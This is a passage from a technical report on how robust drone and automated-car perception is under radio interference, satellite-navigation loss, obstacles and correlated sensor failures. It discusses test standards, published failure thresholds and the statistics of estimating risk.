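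In *Jammertest* (2026), Norwegian authorities describe the interference-testing event they run. They transmit noise and false satellite signals, and rebroadcast genuine signals picked up elsewhere. Mountains shield the mainland from these transmissions. At the local airport, fixed-wing drones, helicopters and aeroplanes fly instrument approaches under jamming. Participants receive a schedule beforehand and a log of the actual transmissions afterwards, so they can match each fault to its cause. They can also return the following year to test a repair against the same signal.

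The trials have produced no public failure rate. The organisers do not collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on participants to publish their own findings. Manufacturers have an obvious reason to publish successes first. For example, the Spanish company UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía says that its autopilot and visual navigation system kept a drone stable and on its mission in every scenario in 2025 (*UAV Flight Control Demonstrates Resilience Under Electronic Warfare at Jammertest 2025*, Defense Advancement). This claim is hard to assess without a figure for position error, because a drone can continue its mission while flying some distance off course.

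### Immunity standards for aircraft equipment

Aircraft equipment has its own standard for immunity to radio fields, Section 20 of RTCA DO-160. The European version, ED-14G, is "technically equivalent" to the current DO-160G, according to EASA's *AMC 20-158 Aircraft Electrical and Electronic System High-Intensity Radiated Fields (HIRF) Protection*.

*RTCA DO-160 Section 20* summarises the two test methods that make up Section 20. From 10 kHz to 400 MHz, testers inject current into the cable bundles, as in some component tests for cars. From 100 MHz upwards, they expose the equipment and its wiring to a radiated field. Injection makes sense at low frequencies because a short cable on a test bench picks up little energy from a wave many metres long, while the wiring of a large aircraft can pick up a good deal.

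A statement that a component "meets Section 20" is incomplete unless it gives the test category. The test equipment supplier ATEC explains that a category consists of two letters, the first for the injected current and the second for the radiated field. There are 7 categories for the current and 10 for the field, which differ in severity, type of modulation or both.

Crewed aircraft have to withstand far stronger electromagnetic fields than ordinary drones do. One electromagnetic environment in the US helicopter rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, has a field strength of 200 V/m from 100 kHz to 400 MHz and peaks of 7,200 V/m between 4 and 6 GHz. According to Kubacki and colleagues, typical commercial drones only have to withstand 10 V/m under the general standard IEC 61000-4-3.

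Section 20 covers tests of equipment, not of a complete aircraft in flight. A flight controller tested alone can pass and still receive false data from a compass connected by an unshielded cable. Researchers have therefore also exposed whole drones to radio fields.

### What field strength makes a drone fail?

The table combines three sources. *Review of Intentional Electromagnetic Interference on UAV Sensor Modules and Experimental Study* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier experiments. ASSURE, a university research alliance funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tested a high-performance commercial drone and a do-it-yourself drone, and reported the results in *Evaluate Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Electromagnetic Compatibility (EMC)* (2023). The VHF band includes FM radio and some television channels.

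| Test | Field strength | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test reviewed by Kim and colleagues | 10 V/m | Only the GPS module is affected, by a signal in its own band |
| ASSURE, mobile phone and radar frequencies | 11–55 V/m | No significant effect |
| ASSURE, VHF, first set-up | Up to 24 V/m | Both drones' radio links fail at times, and one compass is wrong |
| Kubacki and colleagues, mobile phone frequencies | 30 V/m or more | Drones fly erratically or fall |
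| Another test reviewed by Kim and colleagues | 55 V/m or more | Unrealistic readings of battery temperature and vertical speed |
| ASSURE, VHF, later set-up | 113–180 V/m | Thresholds for significant effects on the two drones |

ASSURE's results seem to conflict with those of Kubacki and colleagues. Both used mobile phone frequencies, but ASSURE's drones withstood fields that made the others fall. The most likely explanation is that the drones were doing different things during the tests. Kubacki and colleagues taped a drone loosely to a table so that it could rise only slightly, ran its motors and increased the field until the drone dropped. They blame currents in the motor cables, which make the propellers turn unevenly. ASSURE compared sensor and autopilot data with the field on and off, and the nearly constant tilt readings in its published example suggest that the drone was standing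 still. Such a test would not show whether the field disturbs the motors in flight.

Kubacki and colleagues also observed much stronger effects when the electric field was horizontal, parallel to the cables in the drone's arms. A test with only a vertical field could therefore have given a much more favourable result. Kubacki and colleagues do not state how many drones they tested or how often the runs ended in a fall, so 30 V/m is a threshold for some drones and does not show how often drones lose control at that field strength.

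ASSURE's own results are also inconsistent. The do-it-yourself drone showed compass and radio faults in the first set-up, where the field did not exceed 24 V/m, but its thresholds in the later set-up were between 113 and 176 V/m. The team had moved the drones further from the antenna for the later tests, because the field close to an antenna does not behave like a simple wave and a single figure in volts per metre describes it poorly. The later values are therefore more reliable. The team still used the 24 V/m figure for the commercial drone's radio link to calculate a safe distance of 89 m from a 150 kW television transmitter, which is sensibly cautious.

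A field's frequency matters at least as much as its strength. ASSURE also flew a drone between two metal plates in a 60 Hz field of 2,000 V/m, as might occur near a power line, and found no harmful effects. A 60 Hz wave is 5,000 km long, so a 20 cm cable picks up very little of it. The two drones were sensitive to different parts of the VHF band, so ASSURE recommends testing each model across the whole band.

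### From field strength to safe distance

The public may legally be exposed to stronger electric fields than many drones are built to withstand. European exposure limits rise to 61 V/m above 2 GHz, about six times the usual drone test level. Kubacki and colleagues propose three test levels: up to 10 V/m for recreational drones, 30 to 61 V/m for commercial flights in cities, and up to 200 V/m for military, rescue and industrial drones.

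They recommend keeping popular drones at least 20 m from mobile phone antennas. Their formula for field strength is E = 7√P/R, where P is the effective radiated power in watts and R is the distance in metres. For a 10 kW antenna and a 30 V/m limit, it gives 23 m rather than 20 m. A drone that can withstand no more than 10 V/m would need 70 m. These distances apply in the antenna's main beam, which normally points towards the horizon, so a drone is more likely to enter it than a pedestrian is.

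For airport surveillance radars, ASSURE recommends that drones stay at least 1,200 m away. Neither drone failed at the highest radar-frequency fields that the team could produce, 38 and 55 V/m, so both might tolerate a shorter distance. But the safe distance also depends on the radar's power. The calculation assumes a transmitter power of 25 kW, or about 63 MW after multiplying by the antenna's gain. The example in the section on whole-vehicle tests used 2.5 GW. With a radar that powerful, the same field would extend more than six times as far, to over 7 km.

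### Losing the radio link in flight

ASSURE also tested the do-it-yourself drone in the air, hovering about 3.7 m from an antenna that transmitted interference in the band of the drone's control link. The team had programmed the drone to climb to 5 m, return to its launch point and land if it lost the link. The interference-to-signal ratio is the strength of the interference relative to the control signal, so 0 dB means the two are equally strong.

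| Interference-to-signal ratio | Result | Time until the failsafe started |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 dB | Link lost | 8 s |
| 0.6 dB | Link lost | 10 s |
| −3.8 dB | Link lost | 41 s |
| −9.1 dB | No significant effect | – |

The three failsafes worked as programmed. These results agree with ASSURE's tests on the ground, which supports using the cheaper ground test to find the point where a link breaks. But four flights with one drone are too few to estimate a failure rate.

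During a 41 s delay, a drone travelling at 10 m/s would cover 410 m, and the pilot might have only intermittent control. Satellite navigation was still working, so the failsafe could bring the drone back. If the same interference also blocked the satellite signals, the drone would detect the loss of its link to the pilot but would be unable to navigate home. Testing the two failures separately would not reveal this problem.

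### Compass errors that outlast the interference

A compass fault can be particularly hard to notice. In ASSURE's chamber, the vertical reading of the do-it-yourself drone's external compass jumped from 0.18 to 0.231 gauss in a VHF field and stayed there after the field stopped. A second compass inside the autopilot's housing was hardly affected, so software that compared the two could have detected the fault.

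In a stronger field, the GPS receiver also reported an impossible negative value for its accuracy. The chamber had no satellite signals, so this test cannot show what field strength would have disrupted a working position fix.

Shielding reduced both drones' sensitivity to interference. ASSURE recommends shielding the control link, the GPS receiver and the compass, leaving only the antennas uncovered. The compass shield has to be made of a non-magnetic metal such as copper, which blocks radio waves but lets the Earth's steady magnetic field through.

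Power lines disturb a compass more directly, through their magnetic field. A long straight wire carrying a current I, in amperes, produces a field of

B = 0.2·I/r

microtesla (µT) at a distance of r metres. With 1,000 A at 10 m, this gives 20 µT. The horizontal part of the Earth's field, which a compass uses to find north, is also about 20 µT in much of Europe and North America. If the two are at right angles and the current is steady, the compass is 45 degrees out. Real lines have several conductors whose fields partly cancel, and the field of an alternating current reverses many times a second, which software can partly average out.

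ASSURE flew drones along alternating-current lines of 69 to 500 kV and a 250 kV direct-current line. The magnetic fields clearly disturbed the compasses but had no observable effect on the gyroscopes, accelerometers, GPS receivers, motors or batteries. The team considers the common safety limit of 180 µT much too strict and suggests at least 3,000 µT. The higher limit only makes sense for a drone that does not need its compass, since 3,000 µT is about 60 times the strength of the Earth's magnetic field. ASSURE recommends using a source of heading other than the compass near power lines.

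### Injecting inertial faults

Disturbing an inertial sensor directly takes a strong field. Kim and colleagues measured which frequencies a flight controller emitted most strongly, then exposed it to an amplified signal of about 100 W at two of them. The gyroscope and accelerometer readings did not change. The team attributes this to the small size of the circuits, which pick up little energy, and to their digital signals of several volts, which are harder to alter than the millivolt signals of an analogue sensor.

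Testers who want to know how a drone copes with faulty inertial data therefore usually add the fault in software. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System*, connected a real flight computer to a simulated small fixed-wing drone. The computer receives simulated sensor data and sends back control commands, and the simulation calculates how the drone would respond. This arrangement is called hardware in the loop. The faults follow the formula

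y_s(t) = k(t)·y(t) + d(t)

y is the correct value at time t, y_s is the value the flight computer receives, k is a scaling factor and d is an added error. Without a fault, k = 1 and d = 0. The last two columns are worked examples for a gyroscope.

| Fault | k and d | Reading in a turn of 10°/s | Reading when not turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | k = 1.05, d = 0 | 10.5°/s | 0°/s |
| Constant error | k = 1, d = 0.5°/s | 10.5°/s | 0.5°/s |
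| Drift | k = 1, d grows over time | Increasingly wrong | Increasingly wrong |
| Disconnection | k = 0, d = 0 | 0°/s | 0°/s |

The scale fault and the constant error look identical in the turn. In straight flight, the scale fault has no effect, while the constant error adds up to 30 degrees of false rotation a minute. A disconnected gyroscope appears to work until the drone turns. The result of a fault injection test therefore depends heavily on the manoeuvre, so a good test repeats each fault in hover, cruise and turns.

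Li and colleagues found that inertial drift or disconnection disrupted the drone's mission, but the drone could still land. This result may not apply to cheaper drones, because the flight computer they used has two attitude sensors and two satellite receivers and can switch between them automatically. They checked the simulation against the altitude and speed of a real flight in steady cruise, which is weak evidence that it is accurate when a fault makes the drone pitch or roll violently.

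### Flying without satellites near the ground

A drone that loses satellite navigation can estimate its movement from successive camera images and inertial data, a method called visual-inertial odometry. Each estimate starts from the previous one, so the errors accumulate. To correct them, the drone has to recognise something whose position it already knows.

The German innovation agency SPRIN-D tested drones without satellite navigation in a competition on an airbase in Bavaria. The drones had to visit a series of flags along a 9 km course while staying below 25 m. The organisers marked the flags on a paper map with an uncertainty of about 20 m and gave it to the teams 30 minutes before the flight. They did not allow teams to map the area in advance.

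Only three of the nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 m, according to *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025), written by the winning team from Prague. The two besides the Prague team drifted badly and reached at most two flags. For most teams, the greatest difficulty was getting reliable odometry at all. Some tried to match camera images with satellite photographs, but this was highly unreliable at such low altitudes because trees and façades look very different from above.

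The winning drone used a lidar to build a height map of its surroundings at 1 m resolution. Its software kept only height differences of more than 5 m, such as those at the edges of buildings and tall trees, and searched for the same pattern in public elevation data. A particle filter tracked many possible positions at once, moved them all according to the odometry and gave more weight to those where the height pattern matched.

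The table lists the winning team's competition flights. The errors are root-mean-square values, which give large errors extra weight. Average speed is the flight length divided by the duration.

| Terrain | Length | Error, odometry and compass only | Error, with height matching | Average speed | Why the flight ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m | 1.5 m/s | Test finished |
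| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m | 1.6 m/s | Software fault |
| Urban and open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m | 1.7 m/s | Low battery |
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m | 1.2 m/s | Hardware fault |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m | 1.4 m/s | Low battery |
| Urban and open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m | 1.5 m/s | Low battery |

Height matching helped most when the odometry was poor. In the last two flights it slightly increased the error. However, the team had to reconstruct the true path from camera and lidar recordings, which was accurate only to within about 5 m, so differences of 1 or 2 m mean little. An earlier test flight with satellite reference data provides stronger evidence. The team deliberately gave the software a starting position 32 m from the true one, and by the end of the flight the error was about 4 m.

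No flight in the table ended because of a navigation error, but none came close to completing the 9 km course. At 1.5 m/s, that would take 100 minutes, far longer than any of these flights lasted. Werner and colleagues state that flights of more than 1 km consistently ended because of the battery, but their table shows this for only one of the three. Of the other two, one ended with a software fault and one with a hardware fault.

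The compass was off by up to 30 degrees in places. A drone that flies 100 m with a 30-degree error ends up 50 m to the side of its course. Height matching could correct this if there were enough tall objects nearby. Over open fields the drone relied mostly on odometry, which needed a soft mounting to protect the camera and inertial sensors from motor vibration. When this mounting failed, drift rose sharply.

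### Recognising a city from 100 metres

Matching a camera image with a map works much better from higher up. *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (Terlizzi and Fathian, 2026) used recordings from seven real flights at about 100 m over American towns. The method finds buildings in images from a downward-facing camera and joins them into a map. It then connects neighbouring buildings into triangles and describes each triangle and the three around it with 32 numbers, which include angles, perimeters and building shapes.

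The software looks for similar groups of triangles in a public database of building outlines. Each match gives a possible position, which counts as a vote for a 100 m square. Votes from correct matches fall in the same place, while those from wrong matches are spread over the whole map. The comparison does not use colours or shadows, so a change of season should affect it less than it affects matching with satellite photographs.

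| Search radius | Search area | Flights located within 100 m | Final error in those flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km | 113 km² | 7 of 7 | 5–40 m |
| 9 km | 254 km² | 7 of 7 | 4–38 m |
| 12 km | 452 km² | 5 of 7 | 8–41 m |

The other methods that Terlizzi and Fathian tested found none of the seven positions in the two larger areas. The number of buildings in the search area doesn't fully explain the two failures, because the method failed with about 261,000 and 277,000 buildings but succeeded with 273,000. How distinctive the buildings below the drone are probably matters too.

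These errors were measured at the end of flights of 0.4 to 3.2 km, after the camera had captured 30 to 133 buildings. A drone that loses satellite navigation needs a position estimate well before then, so the time to the first correct fix would be an equally useful measure. An error of 40 m is small enough for heading to a landing site but not for flying between buildings, which requires detecting the obstacles themselves.

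### Wires, branches, dust and glare

The speed at which a drone can fly safely depends on how far ahead it can reliably detect an obstacle. If this distance is r, the braking condition from the section on hidden road users becomes v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ r, again with delay t and braking rate a. Solving for speed gives

v ≤ a·(√(t² + 2r/a) − t)

The winning drone in the SPRIN-D competition kept an obstacle map of up to 60 by 60 m centred on itself, so it could plan around obstacles at most 30 m straight ahead. Assuming a delay of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², it could fly at up to 13.6 m/s and still stop within that distance. With a 30 m map, which the team used when computing power was short, the limit is 9.1 m/s. Werner and colleagues attribute the limit on their speed, and therefore on their range, to the size of the map.

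These limits apply only if the sensors detect an obstacle as soon as it enters the map. A wire 2 cm thick spans an angle of 0.06 degrees at a distance of 20 m. A camera that spreads a 90-degree view over 1,280 pixels has about 0.07 degrees per pixel, so the wire is less than one pixel wide and may blend into the background. At 5 m, the wire is about three pixels wide. If the drone first detects it at that distance, the safe speed is 4.6 m/s.

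A lidar can miss a wire because most of its beams pass to either side. Even when some beams hit the wire, it can disappear from the drone's map. The competition drone used an occupancy map, which divides space into small cubes and estimates the probability that each contains something solid. A beam that hits the wire raises the probability for that cube, but beams that pass through the same cube without hitting the wire lower the probability again. Thin branches can disappear from the map in the same way. A more cautious setting would keep the branches but might also mark every gap in the foliage as solid.

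Dust and smoke cause the opposite error. Like fog, they produce false lidar points, so a harmless cloud can look solid and the drone may not fly through it. A drone's own rotors often raise dust just before landing, when it most needs to detect the ground. In the competition, the drones faced artificial smoke and had to avoid curtains of water that a fire engine sprayed across the course.

Glare can also cause false motion readings. Many drones have an optical flow sensor, a small downward-facing camera that measures how fast the ground moves past. When Kim and colleagues shone a laser into a stationary sensor on a laboratory bench, it registered movement. They warn that a flight controller might steer to counter this false movement. Low sun reflected from water is much less concentrated than a laser, and a bench test cannot show how often such glare would have the same effect.

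### Success rates depend on density, distance and speed

A statement that a drone completed 90 percent of its flights through a forest says little without the number of trees in its way. If there are n obstacles per square metre and the drone and an average trunk have a combined width of w, a straight path of length D meets about

N = n·w·D

obstacles. With one tree per 20 m², a combined width of 1 m and a path of 1 km, N is 50. If the drone fails to avoid one tree in a hundred, and the failures are independent, it completes the flight with a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. In a forest with half as many trees, the same drone would complete 78 percent of its flights. If flying faster raised the failure rate to three trees in a hundred, the success rate in the denser forest would drop to 22 percent.

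Testers should therefore report the density, distance and speed along with the number of attempts, and count late or unnecessary avoidance separately from collisions. The six SPRIN-D flights in the table covered 6.4 km, and none is listed as ending in a collision. This is encouraging for flight at about walking pace, but at 10 m/s the same drone would have far less time to detect a branch.

### Scoring the avoidance of other aircraft

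Other aircraft are a different problem because they move fast and may be hard to see against the ground or the sun. A detect-and-avoid system looks for them and steers the drone away or tells the pilot how to do so. Its usual score is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a collision with the system / probability of a collision without it

Actual collisions are rare even in simulation, so testers often count near mid-air collisions instead. This usually means that two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically of each other at the same moment. Testers simulate many encounters that resemble real air traffic, with and without the system, and divide the risk of a near mid-air collision with the system by the risk without it. A ratio of 0 means that the system removes all of the risk, 1 means that it makes no difference, and a value above 1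 means that it makes flying more dangerous.

Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system. With the system, 240 of these remain, and 60 new ones occur because the drone turned into the path of an aircraft that would otherwise have missed it. The risk ratio is 300/2,000, or 0.15. It is more informative to report 0.12 for unresolved encounters and 0.03 for induced ones separately, because better sensors might reduce the first while more cautious manoeuvres could increase the second.

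The sensors limit how low the risk ratio can go. If a camera misses 5 percent of approaching aircraft, even perfect manoeuvres leave a risk ratio of about 0.05. If the sun is in the camera's view in a tenth of encounters, and the camera misses 70 percent of aircraft in those encounters, the overall share missed rises to 11.5 percent and the best possible risk ratio more than doubles. A simulation that gives the camera the same detection rate in all directions would not show this increase. Flight tests with real aircraft approaching from different directions, including out of the sun, can supply the detection rates that the simulation needs.

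Some systems locate other aircraft solely from the positions those aircraft broadcast by radio. This works in glare and haze, but the drone compares the broadcast positions with its own, and both normally come from satellite navigation. Jamming can deprive the drone of both at once, and spoofing can make it miscalculate its position relative to an aircraft outside the affected area. A risk ratio measured with intact satellite signals does not apply under jamming or spoofing.

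## From counted failures to an estimate of risk

Most tests start with the difficulty already in place, such as a child behind a parked car, mud on the lens or an active transmitter. On the road, such conditions may be rare, and a perception failure does no harm if nobody is in the way. The failure rate in a stress test is therefore only one of the numbers needed to estimate risk.

### Exposure, failure and harm

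For a single condition, the risk per kilometre is

risk = E · F · H

E is how often the car meets the condition per kilometre, F is the probability that perception then fails, and H is the probability that the failure injures someone. *EMI Risk Analysis*, from In Compliance Magazine, uses a similar product for electromagnetic interference, multiplying the severity of a hazard by its probability and by a factor for the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm.

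All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car | Strong radio field near a transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (E) | Once per 50,000 km | Once per 1 million km |
| Perception fails (F) | 5% | 40% |
| The failure injures someone (H) | 20% | 1% |
| Resulting risk | One injury per 5 million km | One injury per 250 million km |

The radio field makes perception fail eight times as often in the test as the first situation does, but it causes one-fiftieth as many injuries on the road. A fleet that drives a billion kilometres a year would injure 4 people in the radio field and 200 in the first situation.

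Exposure is often the hardest factor to measure. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few dangerous encounters with hidden road users, and there is no continuous record of the radio fields that cars drive through. Accident reports do not replace that record, because interference is hard to reconstruct afterwards and, according to In Compliance Magazine, most investigators are unfamiliar with it. The lack of accidents officially attributed to interference is therefore weak evidence that the risk is low.

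The three factors must also refer to the same condition. Suppose half of all encounters take place on dry roads, where perception fails in 1 percent of encounters and 10 percent of failures injure someone. The other half take place on wet roads, where the rates are 9 and 50 percent. Multiplying the average failure rate (5 percent) by the average harm rate (30 percent) suggests that 1.5 percent of encounters cause injury. The correct figure is 2.3 percent, because failures are both more common and more likely to injure someone on wet roads. Testers should therefore calculate the risk for each condition separately and then add up the results.

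### What a clean record can show

If perception fails with probability p in each trial, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, a tester can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 percent. In the pedestrian example, a rate of 1 percent would still mean one injury per 25 million km. A single failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. With very few trials, the exact formula is more accurate than 3/n. The three drone failsafes that worked in the radio-link flights described earlier are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63 percent.

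In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), Gottschalk and Rottmann apply this calculation to fatal accidents. From German traffic figures for 2019, they estimate that human drivers cover at least 250 million km for each fatal accident they cause. To show with 95 percent confidence that an automated car is no worse than human drivers, its developer would need 750 million km without a fatal accident. At an average of 50 km/h, 100 cars driving day and night would take 17 years to cover that distance.

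The perception system would need even more evidence, because it can account for only part of the acceptable risk and the public may expect automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. In their most favourable case, Gottschalk and Rottmann estimate that testing would require 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about €1.2 trillion to label, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Automatic labelling could reduce this cost but would not shorten the distance that has to be driven.

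### Why 300 tests may count as far fewer

The bound assumes that trials are independent, but successive camera images are correlated because they show almost the same scene. Gottschalk and Rottmann treat images taken less than 1 m apart as highly correlated and images taken 10 m apart as nearly independent.

A standard correction for clustered data gives the effective number of trials as

n_eff = n/(1 + (m − 1)·r)

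where m is the number of images per run and r is the correlation between results within a run. If 300 images come from ten runs and r is 0.5, they are worth only about 19 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 to about 15 percent. A clean record contains no failures from which to estimate r, so this value has to come from other tests.

Separate runs can also share a cause of failure. Three hundred runs with one car cannot reveal that one car in fifty leaves the factory with a loose cable shield. A simulation without random variation produces the same result every time, so 300 repetitions count as one trial. Passing an immunity test 300 times at 240 MHz is weak evidence that the system would pass at 250 MHz, because a circuit's design largely determines the frequencies at which it fails.

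Tests also lose their independence if developers adjust the software until it passes them and then count those passes as evidence. Testing on new scenarios solves this problem, but after each later software update it is unclear how much of the earlier evidence still applies. Berk (2018) lists the mathematical treatment of such changes among the problems researchers have not fully solved.

### Two sensors that fail together

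Redundancy seems to offer a way around these enormous test distances. If a car brakes whenever either its camera or its lidar detects an object, it misses the object only when both fail. For two sensors that each miss a share p of objects, the probability that both miss the same one is

p_both = p² + ρ·p·(1 − p)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if the sensors always fail together. If each sensor misses p = 1 percent of objects and the failures are independent, the sensors jointly miss 0.01 percent. With ρ = 0.3, they jointly miss 0.31 percent, which is 31 times as many. At this correlation, the lidar misses 31 percent of the objects that the camera misses.

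A third sensor helps much less than one might expect. The last row of the table uses the beta-binomial model, which allows for dependent errors, while the ordinary binomial model assumes independence. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) considers the beta-binomial as one of two models for redundant sensors.

| Sensors that each miss 1% of objects | All miss, independent failures | All miss, correlation of 0.3 |
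|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.14% |

If a vehicle brakes whenever any one sensor detects an object, the false alarms from all its sensors add up. Requiring two sensors to detect the object before the vehicle brakes would reduce false alarms, but a miss by either sensor would then prevent braking, and the combined miss rate would be nearly 2 percent.

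To show that a system with two sensors misses fewer than one object in a million, testers need 3 million trials without a miss. If they knew that the sensors failed independently, they could instead show that each misses fewer than one in a thousand, which takes about 3,700 such trials per sensor. But Gottschalk and Rottmann calculate that proving the correlation between the sensors' failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. Even a correlation of 0.01 would limit the saving to a factor of about 100.

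They also measured correlations between neural networks that classified handwritten letters and small photographs. Even the most dissimilar pairs, with separate training data and different designs, had a correlation close to 0.6. When each network saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was below 0.3. Training the networks to make different mistakes lowered the correlation further but eventually made them less accurate. These are toy tasks, and a camera and a radar differ far more than two views of a digit. The experiments show that developers cannot assume independence, but they do not measure how strongly the failures of real car sensors correlate.

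Several methods take measured correlation between sensor errors into account. Berk (2017) calculates how much test driving is needed to show that a set of correlated sensors meets a target such as one safety-relevant perception error in 100 million hours. Qiu, Bazan and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability assessment of multi-sensor perception system in automated driving functions*, model three correlated sensors whose errors also tend to persist from one moment to the next.

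### Heavy spray and strong fields

Sensors can fail independently in any given weather and still have correlated failures over a year. Suppose a car drives in heavy spray 2 percent of the time. In spray, its camera and lidar each miss 40 percent of objects, and otherwise they each miss 0.2 percent. Over the year, each sensor misses about 1 percent of objects. Both miss the same object 0.32 percent of the time, nearly always in spray, and the overall correlation between their failures is about 0.3. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) therefore recommends modelling any influence that acts on several components as a dependency between them.

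Spray from a lorry can wet the camera lens, the lidar window and the radar cover at once, while the drops in the air reduce the camera's contrast and weaken the lidar's echoes. A strong radio field can enter the cables of several sensors together, or disturb a power supply or computer that they share. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. A second identical unit gives little protection, because the same disturbance is likely to affect both units in the same way. Different types of sensor are better, but they still need separate power and data paths.

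### Electromagnetic disturbance as a managed risk

IEEE 1848 is a standard for managing the risks of electromagnetic disturbance over a product's whole life, from specification and design to repair and disposal. IEEE (2021) describes it as a set of practical methods for hardware and software. While the standard was still in development, Pissoort and Armstrong argued in *Why is the IEEE Developing a Standard on Managing Risks* that no immunity test, however strong its field, can by itself show that a digital system is safe enough.

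Part of their argument compares an acceptable level of risk with the coverage of ordinary immunity tests. If the acceptable risk is one death per million people per year, and electromagnetic disturbance is allowed to account for a tenth of it, the target is one death per 10 million people per year. Members of standards teams told them that ordinary immunity tests cover 80 to 95 percent of the disturbances in a typical day or week. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a disturbance outside the tested range does not always cause a failure, and few failures kill anyone. But the 3/n bound leads to a similar conclusion, because no laboratory could run enough independent trials to show such a low rate.

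Their example of untested combinations is more persuasive than they realised, because they underestimated the testing time. For a controller with four 8-bit inputs and sixteen on-off inputs, they calculate that trying every combination at 100 nanoseconds each would take 2.3 days per test frequency. That assumes 2⁴¹ combinations, but there are 2⁴⁸, which would take almost 11 months.

They also describe two pieces of equipment that withstood 100 V/m with the usual 1 kHz modulation but were sensitive to about 10 mV/m when the modulation matched a circuit's operating frequency. Raising the test level would not have revealed this weakness.

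One solution is to put the electronics in a heavily shielded and filtered enclosure, but this is often too large, heavy or expensive. The alternative in IEEE 1848 is to design the system to detect errors during operation and then correct them, switch to a backup or enter a safe state. *Comparing the Performance of a Matched Filter and Majority Voting* (Lannoo, Van Waes and colleagues) mentions three ways to make redundant channels respond differently to the same disturbance. One channel can carry inverted data, have a different position or orientation, or send the data at a different time. For example, if a disturbance pushes two wires towards a 1, an ordinary copy and an inverted copy of the same bit will no longer match once the inverted copy is flipped back.

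Lannoo and colleagues also simulated two ways for a receiver to decode a disturbed signal. A matched filter, which in effect averages several samples of each bit, generally reduced errors more than a majority vote among the samples. But with a vote, the system can also detect when the samples disagree and treat this as a warning, which may matter more for safety than a lower error rate.

These methods mainly protect digital data, so they would not detect the rainbow bands described earlier, which appear before the camera turns voltages into numbers. In Compliance Magazine also notes that switching to a safe state does not help when a system has to keep operating, as in an aircraft with electronic flight controls.

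Pissoort and Armstrong (2023), in *An Overview of IEEE Std 1848-2020*, present the standard as a source of evidence about interference for a functional safety assessment. The standard does not replace immunity tests or supply a failure rate. According to IEEE's *EMCS Webinar Series* (2025), engineers can use it in any industry, including the car industry, but its first sector-specific part, still in development in 2025, is for machinery. According to In Compliance Magazine's *EMC Risk Management*, users' experience is expected to shape the revision due in 2030.

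### Passing perception errors to the driving software

To estimate H, the probability that a failure causes harm, testers need to know how the car responds to wrong information. They can study this in simulation with a perception error model, which takes the true list of objects from the simulator, adds errors and passes the altered list to the driving software. This method does not require simulated camera images or lidar points.

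Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) built such models in *PEM* by running the perception software from Apollo, Baidu's open-source system, on nuScenes recordings and comparing its output with the labels. They divided the car's surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10 m rings, and used four levels of visibility. For each combination of sector, ring and visibility level, the model contains the probability that a detected object disappears, the probability that a missed one reappears, and the typical errors in distance and direction.

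The probabilities of disappearing and reappearing matter because misses often come in long runs. Suppose software processes ten images a second and misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of them. Ten misses in a row would leave the pedestrian off the object list for a full second. If the misses were independent, the probability of this would be one in 10 billion. If each miss has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the probability is almost 4 percent. *The missing link* (2021) makes the connection between errors in single images and dangerous sequences part of a safety case. For instance, repeated position errors can make the software misjudge an oncoming car's speed and lead to an unsafe left turn.

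Piazzoni and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each sensor set-up and scenario. With a camera alone, the car came within 1 m of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs. With lidar, alone or combined with the camera and radar, it never did. The camera set-up detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but misjudged the pedestrian's position, so a tester who counted only missed objects would have overlooked the problem. The result applies to one older version of Apollo, and only a comparison with physical tests could confirm that a real car would do the same.

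### Which errors caused collisions?

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of error using a framework first released in October 2025. The simulated car must cross a junction without traffic lights through a stream of five vehicles that have right of way and travel at up to 54 km/h. The framework removes, adds, moves or delays objects in the list that the driving software receives. The team ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them.

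The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a collision with the error setting divided by the odds without it. The collision rates are calculated from these ratios and a baseline of about 1.3 percent, derived from the study's regression results.

| Injected error | Odds ratio | Approximate collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| A vehicle is missing | 5.20 | 6.3% |
| A sector of the view is blind | 4.92 | 6.0% |
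| Objects are rotated around the car | 2.52 | 3.2% |
| A vehicle that does not exist appears | 2.23 | 2.8% |
| Information arrives late | 1.81 | 2.3% |
| Distances are wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) | 1.9% |

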